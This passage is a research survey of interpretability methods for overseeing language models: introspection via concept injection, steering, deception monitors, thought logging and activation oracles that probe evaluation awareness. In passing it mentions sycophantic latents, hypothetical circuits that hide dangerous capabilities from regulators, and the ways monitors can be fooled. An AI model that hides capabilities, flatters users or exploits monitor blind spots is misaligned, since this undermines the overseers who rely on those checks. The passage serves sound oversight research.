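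A more serious difficulty is that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general. They point out that a rule could be just as accurate if it reported an intervention whenever the size of a state exceeded some threshold, without representing the state as altered.

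Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model for the position, or "none" if it detected nothing. Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so a simple threshold on size can't explain the result. Accuracy was also low when the researchers wrote the concept's word into the text instead of injecting the concept.

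The disagreement is partly about what counts as "introspection", which hardly matters for an alarm, because a model can report a position without naming any concept. The confusion that Singh and colleagues found matters in practice, because if every strange prompt sets off the alarm, it will be of limited use for detecting interventions.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers also don't need labels to compare two versions of a model. They can run the same text through both and look for components whose activations no longer correlate, much as Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across copies of GPT2.

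Macar and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the base model, the assistant made from it by further training, and the assistant with its tendency to refuse requests removed. They plotted the activation of one of the units that promote "No" against the strength of the injection. In the assistant, the unit was most active without an injection, and its activation fell as they added or subtracted more of the concept vector. This pattern remained after they removed refusal, but it was much weaker in the base model.

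Anyone can see this difference in the curves without knowing what the unit represents. It also corresponds to a difference in behaviour. The base model claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as on trials with one, while the assistant made no false claims. Units of this kind affect the answer. When the researchers injected a concept but reset these units to their activations without an injection, the assistant's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The curves show where two models differ, but deciding whether the difference is welcome requires knowing at least this much about its effects.

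### Steering

Someone who steers a model needs an output-side description to know how its output will change, but may not need to know what the steering vector represents. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma better at reporting injections. On 100 concepts not used in training, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, still with no false positives. The vector had no label because it came from an automatic search for numbers that produced the right answers. The researchers later described it by its effects, concluding that it mainly makes the model's reports more assertive.

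A label can also leave out effects that matter. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. They had suspected a connection between refusal and detection because assistants learn to deny having thoughts. An engineer who removed the direction only to stop refusals might not have expected these changes.

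Chalmers discusses a similar problem with experiments that edit a model's stored facts. After researchers altered a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt first mentioned Rome and then left the tower's name blank, the model did not fill in "the Eiffel Tower". The description "the model now believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" correctly predicts the travel advice but not the response to the reversed prompt. Anyone who plans to use the edited model is safer relying on a list of tested effects than on the description of its belief.

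### Monitoring and whose state it is

Monitoring a model for deception requires a referent, because the purpose is to find deception and not just anything unusual. It also requires knowing who is deceiving whom. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are about fraud or fictional liars, and the model deceives its user in two others. A latent that is active in exactly those 52 fits the description "deception" and misses no cases, but in only 2 of its 52 alarms, about 4%, is the model itself deceiving anyone.

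The referent itself must be specified carefully. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. A model can write fiction, play a role or make a mistake without doing either. Concealment is also not always harmful. They imagine one circuit that hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another that keeps home addresses private, and a third that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A monitor for "withholding information" would flag all three, but developers should probably remove only the first.

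Two of Lindsey's experiments separate the text from the model's own state. In one, he injected a concept on the tokens of an unrelated sentence as the model read it. Every model he tested did well above chance both at naming a word related to the concept when asked what it was thinking about and at repeating the sentence exactly when asked to.

In the other experiment, he replaced the model's answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the answer, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The visible conversation was the same up to the question, so the model's reply must have depended partly on its earlier internal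 state. A good test of a deception monitor would likewise keep the text fixed and vary only whether the model was deceiving someone.

Asking the model instead is unreliable. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could still decode the state where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But no method of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

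The change in behaviour matters for deciding whose state a latent represents. A pain latent that is active while a model summarises a hospital novel will affect the summary, but it shouldn't make the model act as though it were in pain. A decoder that only detects the topic of pain can't distinguish a character's pain from the model's own state.

### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Even if a monitor detects which concepts are active and rules out that they are just the topic of the text, it may not show what the model is doing with them. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition still leaves open the model's attitude towards it. A model that represents "there will be a war" might believe it, want it, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or just be translating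 a sentence that mentions it. Philosophers call states such as believing and wanting propositional attitudes.

Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A sparse autoencoder might provide only a list such as "queen", "winning" and the name of the square. That list would not show whether the program intended the move or feared that its opponent would make it.

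Some experiments have found states that resemble beliefs. Chalmers describes a network trained to play Othello, in which probes could decode whether a square held a black or a white piece. When researchers changed the relevant activations to represent white instead of black, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But they could train those probes only because they knew the true position of every piece. No comparable record exists of a model's goals, so it is less clear how to train a probe for them.

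The latent that Anthropic labelled "sycophancy" in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers notes that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The latent might therefore track a tendency in the model's behaviour, the concept of flattery, or an explicit goal to flatter, and a developer would have reason to treat these differently.

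Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no beliefs or desires by proposing a less demanding notion, on which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal. That notion seems sufficient for monitoring, where we need to know whether the model acts to bring the war about or only predicts it. We can investigate this without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

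### Training a model to read activations

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in sentences, which can express attitudes as well as concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained such models to answer any question about another model's activations. As *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains, an oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Researchers insert those activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, add a question, and train a small set of extra weights until the oracle answers correctly.

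*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a training mix in which 37.5% of the examples are about the user, 37.5% ask the oracle to predict the text around an activation in ordinary web pages, 20% ask it to predict the other model's response, and 5% ask it to predict the next step of that model's written reasoning. For the prediction tasks, the text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to know in advance what an activation represents.

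Researchers need other cases to check the oracle's descriptions of content, because the oracle may only be recovering the prompt if the answer is already in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on information that the activations contained but the text did not state. Some of those activations came from fine-tuned models, a kind not included in the oracle's training. A researcher could, for example, train a model not to reveal a particular word, then test whether an oracle can identify that word from the model's activations.

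*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. One proposed remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that agree, but an oracle could make the same mistake every time. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

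It can also be unclear whose state an oracle is describing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gave an oracle activations from three depths in a model, asked "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" with the two options in both orders, and compared the scores for "evaluation" and "deployment". The question is about the model's belief, but activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, and an oracle is itself a capable language model. If the prompt looks like a test, the oracle could infer this and answer "evaluation" even if the model being studied had not drawn that conclusion.

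Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in an experiment on self-knowledge. Llama 3 70B was given a prompt that contradicted a fact it had learned, and had to predict which of three categories described the strength of that fact in its own activations. It was right 46% of the time, while a simple probe given only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The same control would be useful for oracles, because if a reader with only the prompt can answer as accurately, the oracle's success does not show that it has found the model's own belief.
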